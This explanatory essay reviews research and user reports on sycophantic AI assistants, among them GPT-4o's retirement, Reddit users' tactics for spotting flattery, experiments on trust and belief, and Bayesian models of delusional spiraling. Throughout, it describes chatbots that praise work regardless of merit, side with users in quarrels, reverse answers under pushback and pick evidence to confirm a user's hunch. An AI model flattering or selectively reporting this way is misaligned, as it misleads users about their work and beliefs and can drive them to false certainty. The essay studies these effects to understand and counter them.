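According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI announced a new version of ChatGPT in October 2025 that could, if users wanted, behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

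OpenAI justified the retirement by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many preferred it. Free users had lost access in August, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*, and anyone who never changed the default got a newer model.

Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has been removing it there in stages. Its *Deprecations* records that it removed `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February 2026 and scheduled the oldest dated version, from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October. The company plans to shut down the last two, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027.

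*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that the newest dated version of GPT-4o is from November 2024, five months before the flattering update, because OpenAI never released a dated copy of the later model. Outside researchers therefore can't give the April version a set of good and bad stories and count the compliments. Campaigners are now asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers could then run this test only if the archive included the withdrawn April version.

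### How users catch flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how users responded to flattery in the months after the rollback. It draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025. The researchers identified recurring themes and paraphrased the posts they cite to protect the writers' identities.

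Many users distrusted replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question" whatever they had asked. Others tested ChatGPT on work whose quality they already knew. One, who had been relying on it for his startup, deliberately fed it weak business logic and found that it "consistently supports regardless of merit". Some pretended to be someone other than the author, which removes one reason for flattery because the assistant is no longer replying to the author. This resembles the comparison of two strangers' drafts recommended in the economic models.

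Other users gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which sometimes criticised what ChatGPT had praised. One user recommended checking at least three independent sources. The value of this advice depends on how independent the sources are. For example, a compliment from the 50% flatterer raises the probability that a story is good from 30% to 45%. If a second assistant has the same rates but makes unrelated mistakes, its compliment raises the probability to 61%. If both flatter the same stories, the probability stays at 45%. Companies train their assistants in similar ways, so the true figure is probably between the two. Criticism from the second assistant is more informative. If the mistakes are unrelated, it lowers the probability to about 8%.

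Users also looked for contradictions, and noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answers when they rephrased a question or pushed back. This test is useful to beginners because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it detects only verdicts that depend on what the user seems to want, so an assistant that calls every draft excellent, however the user asks, would pass.

Some users also compared ChatGPT with earlier versions, relying on memory, which can be wrong. One user in the study remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, although OpenAI withdrew the April release for flattery.

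Of all these methods, submitting work of known quality comes closest to measuring the flattery rate. But it works best for users who least need the assistant's verdict, because a writer can recognise a compliment as flattery only if she already knows the draft is poor. A beginner who can't judge whether her story is ready won't know whether the assistant is flattering her when it says the story is.

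Testing with deliberately terrible work, as the startup founder did, partly avoids this problem because writing something awful is easier than judging something borderline. The test is useful mainly when the assistant fails it. An assistant that praises a terrible plan will presumably praise a mediocre one too, but one that rejects the terrible plan may still flatter the mediocre one. Results also may not carry over between subjects. A programmer who catches ChatGPT gushing over a routine coding question still doesn't know how often it flatters short stories.

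### How users correct for it

Some users stopped giving ChatGPT's praise any weight. One told the forum that he now skips all compliments and goes straight to the content. This is reasonable if an assistant praises everything, but if it only praises too often, its praise still carries a little information, which he would miss. Another noticed that ChatGPT replied "You're correct" whenever he pushed back. He knew that he wasn't always correct, so he stopped trusting its evaluations.

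More often, users tried to change the assistant's behavior. They wrote custom instructions telling it to challenge faulty reasoning, and asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they hoped for. One user found that "Be" worked better than "You are" at the start of an instruction. Some switched to a rival such as Grok, and others stopped asking AI about personal matters.

Neutral questions are the safest of these remedies because they remove the cue the assistant would otherwise follow. Asking for criticism is riskier. Several users recommended questions such as "What are my weak points?", but an assistant that always finds weak points when asked will find them in a good story too. Its answer can help the user revise, but it doesn't show whether the story is ready. Stricter instructions had a similar limit in Qin and colleagues' experiment, where they lowered the scores without improving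 the ranking.

Users can also discount praise too late. One user wrote that ChatGPT's flattery had convinced him that his project would succeed. He lost that confidence when other people described the flattery as intentional design, and he quit, adding that he couldn't tell what was real any more. An assistant that praises everything provides no evidence for or against a project, so learning that its praise was worthless should only return a person's estimate to what it was before the praise. If the project had looked worth starting then, this discovery alone was no reason to stop.

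### Why the posts can't show how common discounting is

These posts show that some people discount an assistant's praise, and how they do it, but not what share of users do. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 words and phrases such as "flattery", "sycophantic" and "unwarranted". Someone who believes the praise has no reason to write about flattery, so the search mostly found people who had already noticed the problem. The researchers also chose r/ChatGPT because it had more posts on the subject than other AI forums, and they acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than most people.

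The study's percentages don't solve this. About 1.3% of the discussion concerned a loss of trust, and about 8% concerned instructions meant to reduce sycophancy. These estimates come from matching lists of words across the whole collection, and the search terms also included "letter", "press" and "political", which bring in posts about other things. The figures describe what forum users wrote about, so 1.3% is not the share of users who distrust praise.

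The 54,014 users are also only about one in 9,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. Even if every one of them discounted the praise perfectly, the rest could all be credulous or all be sceptical. People may also describe their own habits wrongly. We can't tell from a forum post whether the man who scans past the praise still comes away thinking a little better of his work. A controlled experiment could test this by comparing what people believe with and without a compliment.

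## Experiments on whether people discount machine praise

An experiment on flattery can measure whether people like the assistant more, say they trust it, believe its praise, and act on that praise. These responses don't always change together. Discounting concerns belief and action. If an assistant tells a writer that her short story is excellent and she discounts the praise, she may still enjoy the compliment and rate the assistant highly, but not send the story to a magazine.

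Experiments on belief also need a benchmark for how much weight a compliment deserves, because believing it is a mistake only if the listener gives it more weight than that. The simplest benchmark is praise that has no connection with the work. Such praise is equally likely whether the work is good or bad (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a listener who knows this should not change her estimate of the work at all.

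### Praise with no connection to the work

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested this by having 41 people work with a computer on a shared task. A Japanese paper on computer messages, *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, describes a guessing game in which each participant thought of an animal, the computer asked yes-or-no questions, and the participant said whether its guess was right. The computer gave some participants "sincere praise", some flattery, and the rest generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance.

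Participants who received flattery still reported a better mood, better performance and a higher opinion of the computer than those who got generic feedback. Participants who received sincere praise responded in much the same way. Mood and opinion of the computer are measures of liking, so only the performance rating bears on discounting. If participants had discounted the flattery completely, they would have rated their performance no higher than the generic-feedback group did.

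The experiment was too small to show whether people partly discounted praise they knew was flattery. With 41 people in three groups, or about 14 per group, a true difference between two groups has to be about 1.1 standard deviations to reach statistical significance 80% of the time. If sincere praise raised people's ratings of their own performance by that much and known flattery raised them by half as much, the experiment would have missed the difference between the two about 70% of the time.

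A higher self-rating may also reflect a good mood more than a belief, since someone who has just heard something pleasant may rate many things higher. As far as we know, participants had nothing to lose by rating themselves generously. Paying them for accurate estimates would have given them a reason to set the mood aside.

Flattery from people has similar effects. According to the Japanese paper, earlier research found that people feel better after flattery even when they know it is wrong, and that they like the flatterer more unless the praise is so blatant that they can see the flatterer's motive. The computer in Fogg and Nass's study gave compliments regardless of performance, so participants had no such motive to detect. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds that people readily accept praise that fits a favourable view of themselves, and may automatically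 respond to a chatbot as they would to a person.

This may be a serious weakness when the speaker is an AI assistant. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Gerlich (2024) and Chai and co-authors (2026) for the claim that users generally don't see praise from AI as strategically motivated. People who rely on spotting a motive will then have no reason to be suspicious, even though an assistant with no motive can still praise good and bad work alike.

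Later tests on ordinary computers gave mixed results. *Experience as a Moderator of the Media Equation* (Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, 2004) links people's experience with computers to their tendency to treat computers socially. In its flattery experiment, experienced users were the ones who reacted to the computer as people do to human flattery, and they tended to believe it was telling the truth. Familiarity with a machine therefore doesn't automatically make people more sceptical of it, although experienced users in 2004 had seen very little machine flattery.

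Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, gave people praise or criticism from a computer, by voice or as text. Those who received criticism as text reported higher ability and saw the computer as more intelligent. If they had simply believed the criticism, we would expect them to rate their ability lower. Perhaps they took criticism as a sign that the critic expected more of them. Self-rated ability doesn't directly measure whether someone believed the feedback on their work.

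In a master's thesis, Chiasson (2004) tested children and found little evidence that praise or other social touches in the software mattered, because the children responded positively with or without them. Children may be harder to flatter, or they may have liked the software so much that praise had no room to raise their ratings.

### Believing human advisers

People also believe other people more than economic theory predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang (2006) had participants play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in a laboratory, with a number in place of the story's quality. As the theory predicts, messages carried less information when the sender's and receiver's interests were further apart. But at every level of bias, senders were more truthful, and receivers relied on the messages more, than the theory predicts.

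These receivers had good reason to trust their senders, who were more honest than the model predicts. On average, the receivers earned about as much as predicted. Their trust suited speakers who are reluctant to lie, but it could mislead them with an AI assistant, whose reluctance to give false praise depends on how the company trained it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when people learn that an adviser is biased. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. When the experimenters told participants about the second arrangement, the advisers exaggerated more. Participants discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were worse than when they didn't know about the conflict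 of interest.

For example, suppose advisers with a secret interest add $4 to their honest estimate, and unsuspecting listeners accept the inflated figure. If disclosure leads advisers to add $8 and listeners to subtract $3, the listeners' error grows from $4 to $5 even though they have become more sceptical.

A human adviser can decide to exaggerate more after a disclosure, but an AI assistant could not respond to a warning label that way before its next round of training. A label could still be useless if people don't discount the assistant's praise enough.

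### Verdicts on a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how affirming AI changes people's beliefs about their conduct in personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone who had described a quarrel on a Reddit forum and whom its users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

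After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming model rated its replies 9% higher in quality, were 13% more likely to say they would use it again, and reported 8% to 9% more trust in it. They also believed more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (roughly 5.2, compared with 4.2), and their willingness to apologise or make amends was half a point lower. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had read affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read disapproval.

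In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although an AI system had written the same text for everyone. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, rating it 0.56 points lower for competence and 1.09 points lower for integrity on scales from 0 to 7. But the label had no significant effect on how strongly they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

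People's beliefs suggest that they discount what an AI system tells them only slightly, if at all, although the trust ratings alone would suggest that they do. The confidence intervals don't rule out a modest discount. An experiment of this size would probably have detected it if the AI label had halved the effect of affirmation, but would usually have missed a reduction of a fifth.

The experiments are weaker evidence about praise in particular, because they had no neutral condition. They compared a model that approved with one that condemned, so the one-point gap could come entirely from people believing the condemnation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. But a flatterer's criticism usually deserves more weight than its praise, so we would like to know how much of the gap each produced.

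Participants also had no way of knowing that their assistant would take the same side whatever they had done. A sensible person who doesn't know how often an adviser flatters may well give its verdict some weight. People's initial scepticism about AI was therefore not enough to cancel out the effect of one affirming conversation, but the results don't show how people would respond to an assistant they knew to be a flatterer. Fogg and Nass tested that with a much smaller group.

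### When agreement looks like competence

People can discount flattery only if they recognise it, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that people used such words about as often for the affirming model as for the disapproving one. Affirmation also had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

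Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, describes other experiments, from a preprint, in which participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Agreement should arouse more suspicion than disagreement, because chatbots are more likely to agree with people too much than too little.

Vanity could explain why people trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, but so could sound reasoning. Suppose a user is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and thinks her assistant is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who guesses. A good judge would agree with her 74% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so if the assistant agrees, the probability that it is a good judge rises to about 60%. It would be reasonable for her to trust it more.

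Now suppose she thinks that she has either a good judge or a flatterer who always agrees. The same agreement lowers the probability that she has a good judge from 50% to 43%. Praise also lowers the writer's trust in the adviser in Morris's model, because he knows that the adviser might be a flatterer. The rise in trust that Cheng and colleagues measured is what we would expect if users worry that an AI model might be incompetent but don't consider that it might be flattering them.

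Some of the rise may have nothing to do with accuracy. The integrity score combines six of the items in the preprint's trust questionnaire, including whether the model is truthful, whether it is considerate and whether it has goodwill. A model that sides with you in a quarrel will probably seem considerate even if you doubt its judgment.

### Friendliness, agreement and trust

Some experiments seem to contradict these findings on trust, and Naveed and Fain cite several to show that more agreement doesn't always bring more trust. One of them, by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, varied an assistant's friendliness separately from its agreement with the user. Agreement made a friendly assistant seem less authentic and lowered trust, but it made a less friendly assistant seem more authentic and raised trust.

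Cheng and colleagues found a pattern similar to Sun and Wang's. In one of their experiments, half of the participants read replies in the warm, informal style of a close friend, and half read replies in a neutral, machine-like style. Affirmation raised the integrity score by 0.61 points in the neutral style, but the estimates imply a rise of only about 0.04 in the warm style. The difference between the two styles only just reached statistical significance, so its size is very uncertain. Participants may have thought that the neutral assistant had considered the matter before taking their side, while the warm one would take anyone's side.

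Here too, the warm style affected participants' stated trust but made no significant difference to how far they thought themselves in the right. If that holds generally, an assistant with an obviously sugary manner may annoy people and lose some of their trust without losing much of its influence over them. Many of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues found flattery irritating rather than harmful, but people can be irritated by a compliment without discounting it.

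Naveed and Fain instead made an assistant less agreeable than usual. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions (content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, two told to flatter mildly or strongly, and one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version.

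Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings. Naveed and Fain attribute this to how much the default model already agreed with users. On one set of test questions, its answer matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

These findings are fairly consistent. In both large sets of experiments, people trusted an assistant less when it opposed them. In Naveed and Fain's study, an assistant that agreed more than current models do gained no further trust, and Sun and Wang's results suggest that extra agreement can backfire if the assistant is also very friendly. The studies also differed in what participants had at stake. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend wants to be in the right, but many people don't much mind whether a chatbot agrees with them about plastic bags.

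| Experiment | What the assistant responded to | Comparison | Stated trust | Belief or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | The user's conduct in a real conflict | Approval or disapproval | 8% to 9% higher with approval | With approval, people felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends |
| Naveed and Fain, discussions | Opinions on public policy | Default or accuracy-first | About half a point out of five higher for the default | Opinions changed about equally often; confidence fell in 4% of discussions with the default and 14% with accuracy-first |
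| Naveed and Fain, writing | Draft emails | Default or accuracy-first | Not reported | Similar final quality; 9 words added with the default and 15 with accuracy-first |

In the policy discussions, the closest measure of belief is people's confidence in their opinions. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points out of five after the conversations, and the four versions didn't differ significantly. Flattery therefore didn't detectably raise confidence more than ordinary conversation did. Confidence fell more often with the accuracy-first version, which suggests that people took its objections seriously even though they rated it lower.

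Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly flattering version, compared with 3.6% for the default. Some users may have noticed that the flattering version would agree with anything. But the difference is only about ten discussions and could easily be due to chance.

The accuracy-first version was instructed to push back directly, be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have rated it poorly more for its tone than for its independence. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two.

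### Feedback on emails

Naveed and Fain's second study is closer to the short story, because the assistant commented on people's own writing. Each of 198 participants wrote two emails without help, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and the other to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then asked one of the four versions of the assistant for feedback and revised each email. An AI model graded the first and last drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

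A writer who believes that her draft is excellent has little reason to change it, so revision is one measure of whether people act on praise. People who had feedback from the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, while those with the other versions added between 7 and 9. The difference was clearest between the accuracy-first and mildly flattering versions. A broader measure of how much people changed their text didn't differ significantly between versions.

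Final quality didn't differ detectably either. The average email improved by 0.30 points, and the adjusted final scores were within about 0.04 points of each other. But the accuracy-first version could plausibly have beaten the default by as much as 0.18 points, more than half the average improvement. The emails were short and fairly easy, so good criticism had less room to help.

The design made flattery less likely to do its usual harm. For this task, all four versions were told to give only feedback and were allowed to point out problems with grammar, tone and completeness. Participants had to get feedback at least twice before submitting, so someone who believed the first compliment couldn't send the email straight away. In real use, a writer can stop after one compliment, and the harm from false praise comes from the revisions she then doesn't make.

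The study also didn't measure how good participants thought their emails were, so it can't distinguish people who believed the praise but revised out of obligation from people who ignored the praise and revised because they thought the emails needed work. The trust and satisfaction ratings can't settle this because they come from the policy discussions, which had different participants.

### Three weeks with the same assistant

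People might learn to discount an assistant's praise after hearing enough of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks, randomly assigning each to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval could do harm.

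Throughout the study, people with the affirming assistant found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral assistant did, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood by the assistant as time went on, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. If they were learning to discount its praise, we might expect them to find it less helpful and become less inclined to follow its advice over the weeks, but neither decline is apparent relative to the neutral assistant.

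When people are advised to do what they already wanted to do, their intention to follow the advice is a poor measure of whether they believe it. Someone who plans to skip her cousin's wedding will find "go ahead" easier to follow than a list of reasons to attend, whether or not she trusts the assistant's judgment. A better test would ask her, before and after the conversation, how likely she thinks she is to regret skipping it.

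People with the affirming assistant reported being more certain of their own perspective than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. This supports the suspicion that much of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from disapproval lowering people's confidence. However, in a separate study of single conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated the affirming assistant higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next.

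Studies also disagree about self-image. In the three experiments that Hedrih describes, flattering chatbots made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on desirable traits. After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable effect, and only a weak tendency for people to rate themselves above specific people in their lives. The boost might fade after the conversation, but differences in topic or comparison group could also explain the disagreement.

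People can also prefer an affirming assistant without thinking its judgment is better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, without labels, and choose which one they wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the affirming version. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Trying all three may have helped people notice these differences, because someone who uses only one assistant has nothing to compare it with.

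People in the three-week study also had very little to learn from. Nobody told them whether the approval was deserved, and each heard verdicts only on their own choices, like the writer who received ten compliments in a row on her drafts.

### How to test whether people learn to discount

None of these experiments measured how much people believe praise for their own work over repeated exposure. A study could do so by running as long as the one by Ibrahim and colleagues and using a task whose results someone can check.

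Participants could write a very short story in each of 12 sessions. Between sessions, a panel of independent readers would judge which stories were good, using a standard that about 3 in 10 met. At the next session, each participant would receive the assistant's verdict on their previous story. The assistant would praise 95% of the good stories in every group. It would also praise 5%, 50% or 95% of the other stories, depending on the group to which the participant was randomly assigned. Praise would be worded identically in all three groups, so that differences between the groups could come only from what people had learned about the assistant.

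Before and after each verdict, participants would state the probability that the panel had judged their story good. The researchers would pay them by a rule under which an honest answer earns the most on average, so giving a higher number just because of a good mood would reduce their average earnings. Each participant would then decide whether to pay a small fee to enter the story for a prize that only good stories could win. The stated probabilities would measure belief and the entry decisions would measure action, and we could compare both with the correct answer.

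As in the first short-story example, a compliment should raise an estimate from 30% to 89% in the 5% group and to 45% in the 50% group, and leave it at 30% in the 95% group. Differences in ability between writers would affect only their starting points. In the first session all three groups should respond alike, because participants don't yet know which assistant they have. If people learn to discount, the groups' responses will diverge in later sessions.

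The researchers would also randomise who sees the panel's decision after each verdict. After 12 sessions, a typical participant who sees the decisions would know that about eight of their stories weren't good. If the assistant had praised four of those eight, the odds that its flattery rate is 50% rather than 5% would have risen from even to about 770 to 1. If the participant still responded to its praise as if the rate were 5%, a lack of evidence would not explain it.

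Participants who never see the panel's decisions would have a better excuse for not discounting praise. If they overrated praised stories and the people with feedback didn't, the problem would be that they didn't know the flattery rate, and companies could help by publishing it. To check whether people would use a published rate, the researchers could tell another group the rate at the start. This would repeat Fogg and Nass's test with an exact number, a much larger sample and money at stake.

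A control group that received no verdicts would show how people's confidence in their stories changes with practice alone. After every session, all the groups would also rate how much they liked and trusted their assistant, to show whether people keep giving the 95% assistant high marks after they stop paying to enter the stories it praises.

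## What a rational user can recover from a flattering assistant

The proposed experiment would measure how much more real people trust an assistant's praise than they should. Several researchers have modelled ideal reasoners, who apply Bayes' rule without error and don't care whether a verdict is pleasant. Even these users may become sure of something false if they don't know the assistant is flattering them, and they may miss information that an honest assistant would have given them. Knowing about the flattery protects them from the false belief but can't restore the missing information.

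### Evidence chosen to fit a hunch

Users often tell an assistant what they suspect and ask for more evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who does this without knowing that the assistant is biased toward agreeing with her. She mentions one of her hypotheses, chosen with the probability she assigns to it. The assistant then gives her an example of what she would see if that hypothesis were true, and she treats it as an independent observation of the world.

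Suppose the short story has a 30% chance of being ready, and an honest assistant's remarks are favourable 80% of the time if a story is ready and 40% of the time if it isn't. The flattering assistant ignores the story and applies the same rates to the writer's hunch. Out of 1,000 writers, 300 suspect that their story is ready, and 240 of them hear a favourable remark, as do 280 of the 700 who suspect that it isn't. All 520 raise their estimate to 46%, and the 480 who hear an unfavourable remark lower theirs to 12.5%. The average estimate is still 30%, and would be whatever the stories were like.

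With an honest assistant, the average would move towards the truth, to 39% for ready stories and 26% for the others. Batista and Griffiths proved that the flatterer's examples never move the average, whatever the hypotheses and probabilities. The examples turn up exactly as often as the user already expects, so they can't shift her beliefs on average.

Individual users do change their minds, and they become more confident with every round. After enough rounds, about 300 of the 1,000 writers will be nearly certain that their story is ready, and the other 700 will be nearly certain that it isn't. If none of the stories is ready, those 300 writers will be confidently wrong, even though their only error in reasoning was trusting the source.

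A writer who knew that the assistant's remarks reflected only her own hunch would ignore them. Her estimate would stay at 30%, so she would avoid false certainty but learn nothing.

### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. After the first round, the sequences came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, under one of five sets of instructions.

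| Instructions to the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Present sequences that contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically | 11.8% | Not reported |
| Present sequences that fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the game, with no guidance on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

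People with the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet they became more confident. The chatbot misled them without giving them false information, because all its examples satisfied the true rule. Random examples made most participants much less confident, which was appropriate because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule.

The group whose chatbot praised their thinking did no worse than the default group. In this task, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the warmth of the replies. People found the rule more often when they saw random examples than when they saw examples chosen to contradict them, which suggests that an assistant set to oppose the user is a poor replacement for one that ignores what the user hopes to hear.

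The large gap between the random and default groups is the most secure result. More people dropped out of the random group, and 16.1% of it gave no final confidence rating. But if a sixth of the group dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, its success rate would still be about 25%. The evidence for smaller differences is weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that confirming examples would lead to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the gap between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance. They concluded that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm, but their margin for equivalence was about 12 percentage points either way, which is very wide when the rates are 6% and 8%.

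The study shows that the mechanism in the proof can operate in real conversations. But a typical participant finished in under six minutes and had little at stake in the answer, and people probably start with stronger opinions about a story they have spent months writing.

### A user who suspects the flattery

Long conversations with a chatbot led Allan Brooks to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite his case and ask whether a perfect reasoner with the same suspicion would have spiralled too.

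Their simulated user wants to know which of two answers is true, and starts at 50% for each. A conversation has 100 rounds of four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the true answer with probability 60%.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. Usually it picks at random and reports truthfully, but at a fixed rate, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just stated, even if the claim is false.
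4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. A naive user, who assumes that every report is impartial, multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one. This happens by bad luck in under 1% of conversations with a completely impartial chatbot, but it happens in half of conversations with one that always flatters. The rate was significantly above the impartial baseline even when the chatbot flattered in only one reply out of ten.

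The informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often it flatters. She starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and learns about the rate and the correct answer together. She judges the rate by how often the reports agree with her. She sometimes states one opinion and sometimes the other, so if the chatbot keeps endorsing both, she can tell that it is flattering her.

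How much she should discount a report depends on whether it agrees with her. Suppose she knows that the chatbot flatters half the time. A report that agrees with her might be flattery, so it multiplies the odds of that answer by only 1.14 (0.8 divided by 0.7). A report that contradicts her must be impartial, so it multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by the full 1.5. The same is true of the flatterer's verdicts on short stories, where criticism stays informative even when praise has lost most of its value.

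The informed user avoids nearly all of the false certainty. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, notes that the chart of results for informed users goes up to only 1.5%, while the naive user's chart goes up to 60%. When the chatbot flattered between 10% and 50% of the time, the informed user's rate of false certainty was still significantly above her baseline with an impartial chatbot. From 60% upwards the rate declined, because she could quickly detect such frequent flattery.

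A rational user can still become falsely certain, because a run of agreeable reports may also come from a mostly honest chatbot when the evidence happens to favour her view. She can never rule this out completely, so she sometimes gives the reports too much weight.

Even an ideal reasoner with an honest source will sometimes be 99% sure of something false, but a standard result in probability limits how often. When an answer is false, the odds that a well-informed user gives it can go up or down, but their average stays at the starting value, which here is 1. Being 99% sure means giving odds of 99, and if the odds reached 99 in more than one conversation in 99, the average would exceed 1. The informed user therefore can't become 99% sure of a false answer in more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. She can exceed that limit with some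 chatbots only if she stays below it with others.

This limit holds only if her initial beliefs about flattery are reasonable. Someone who assumes flattery is rare but meets a chatbot that flatters constantly is closer to the naive user. Real rates of flattery are also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues use a rough figure of 50% to 70% for leading models, taken from a 2025 study of how models respond to pushback. Batista and Griffiths cite the same study but add that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the higher figures may overstate how often a model ignores the evidence.

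### What the informed user still loses

The informed user's larger loss is that she learns less about the truth. When Chandra and colleagues' chatbot flattered nearly all the time, she worked out that it was unreliable, and her belief stayed near 50%. When it flattered less often, she moved towards the right answer, but more slowly than with an impartial source. If she is undecided and knows the exact rate of flattery, a reply from a chatbot that flatters half the time gives her a third as much information as an impartial reply, and a reply from one that flatters 90% of the time gives her about 5% as much.

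In the simulation, a rational user can make up for the information lost to flattery by asking more questions, because the chatbot draws new evidence in every round. A writer who asks thirty times about the same story gets thirty descriptions of the same evidence, so she reaches the limit of what the assistant can tell her much sooner.

The simulated user can also detect flattery more easily because she keeps changing the opinion she states. A writer who always presents her work hopefully can't tell whether the assistant's praise is agreement with her or a judgment of the story. To find out, she would have to present some drafts as failures and see whether the verdict changed.

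Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to mention. Naive users reached false certainty less often with this chatbot than with the one that invented claims, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. For informed users, the truthful chatbot was the more dangerous of the two. They suggest that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. The truthful chatbot has to contradict the user whenever both pieces of evidence go against her, so it more closely resembles an impartial source.

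The damage comes from the user not knowing how the chatbot chooses what to report. Suppose she knew that it always reported the more agreeable of two true pieces of evidence. She could then infer from a contradiction that both pieces went against her. Each reply would carry about a third more information than a randomly chosen piece. This advantage depends on the chatbot having few pieces to choose from. With ten, it could nearly always find an agreeable one, and a reply would carry less than a tenth of the information in a random piece. Most short stories contain at least ten things that an assistant could truthfully admire.

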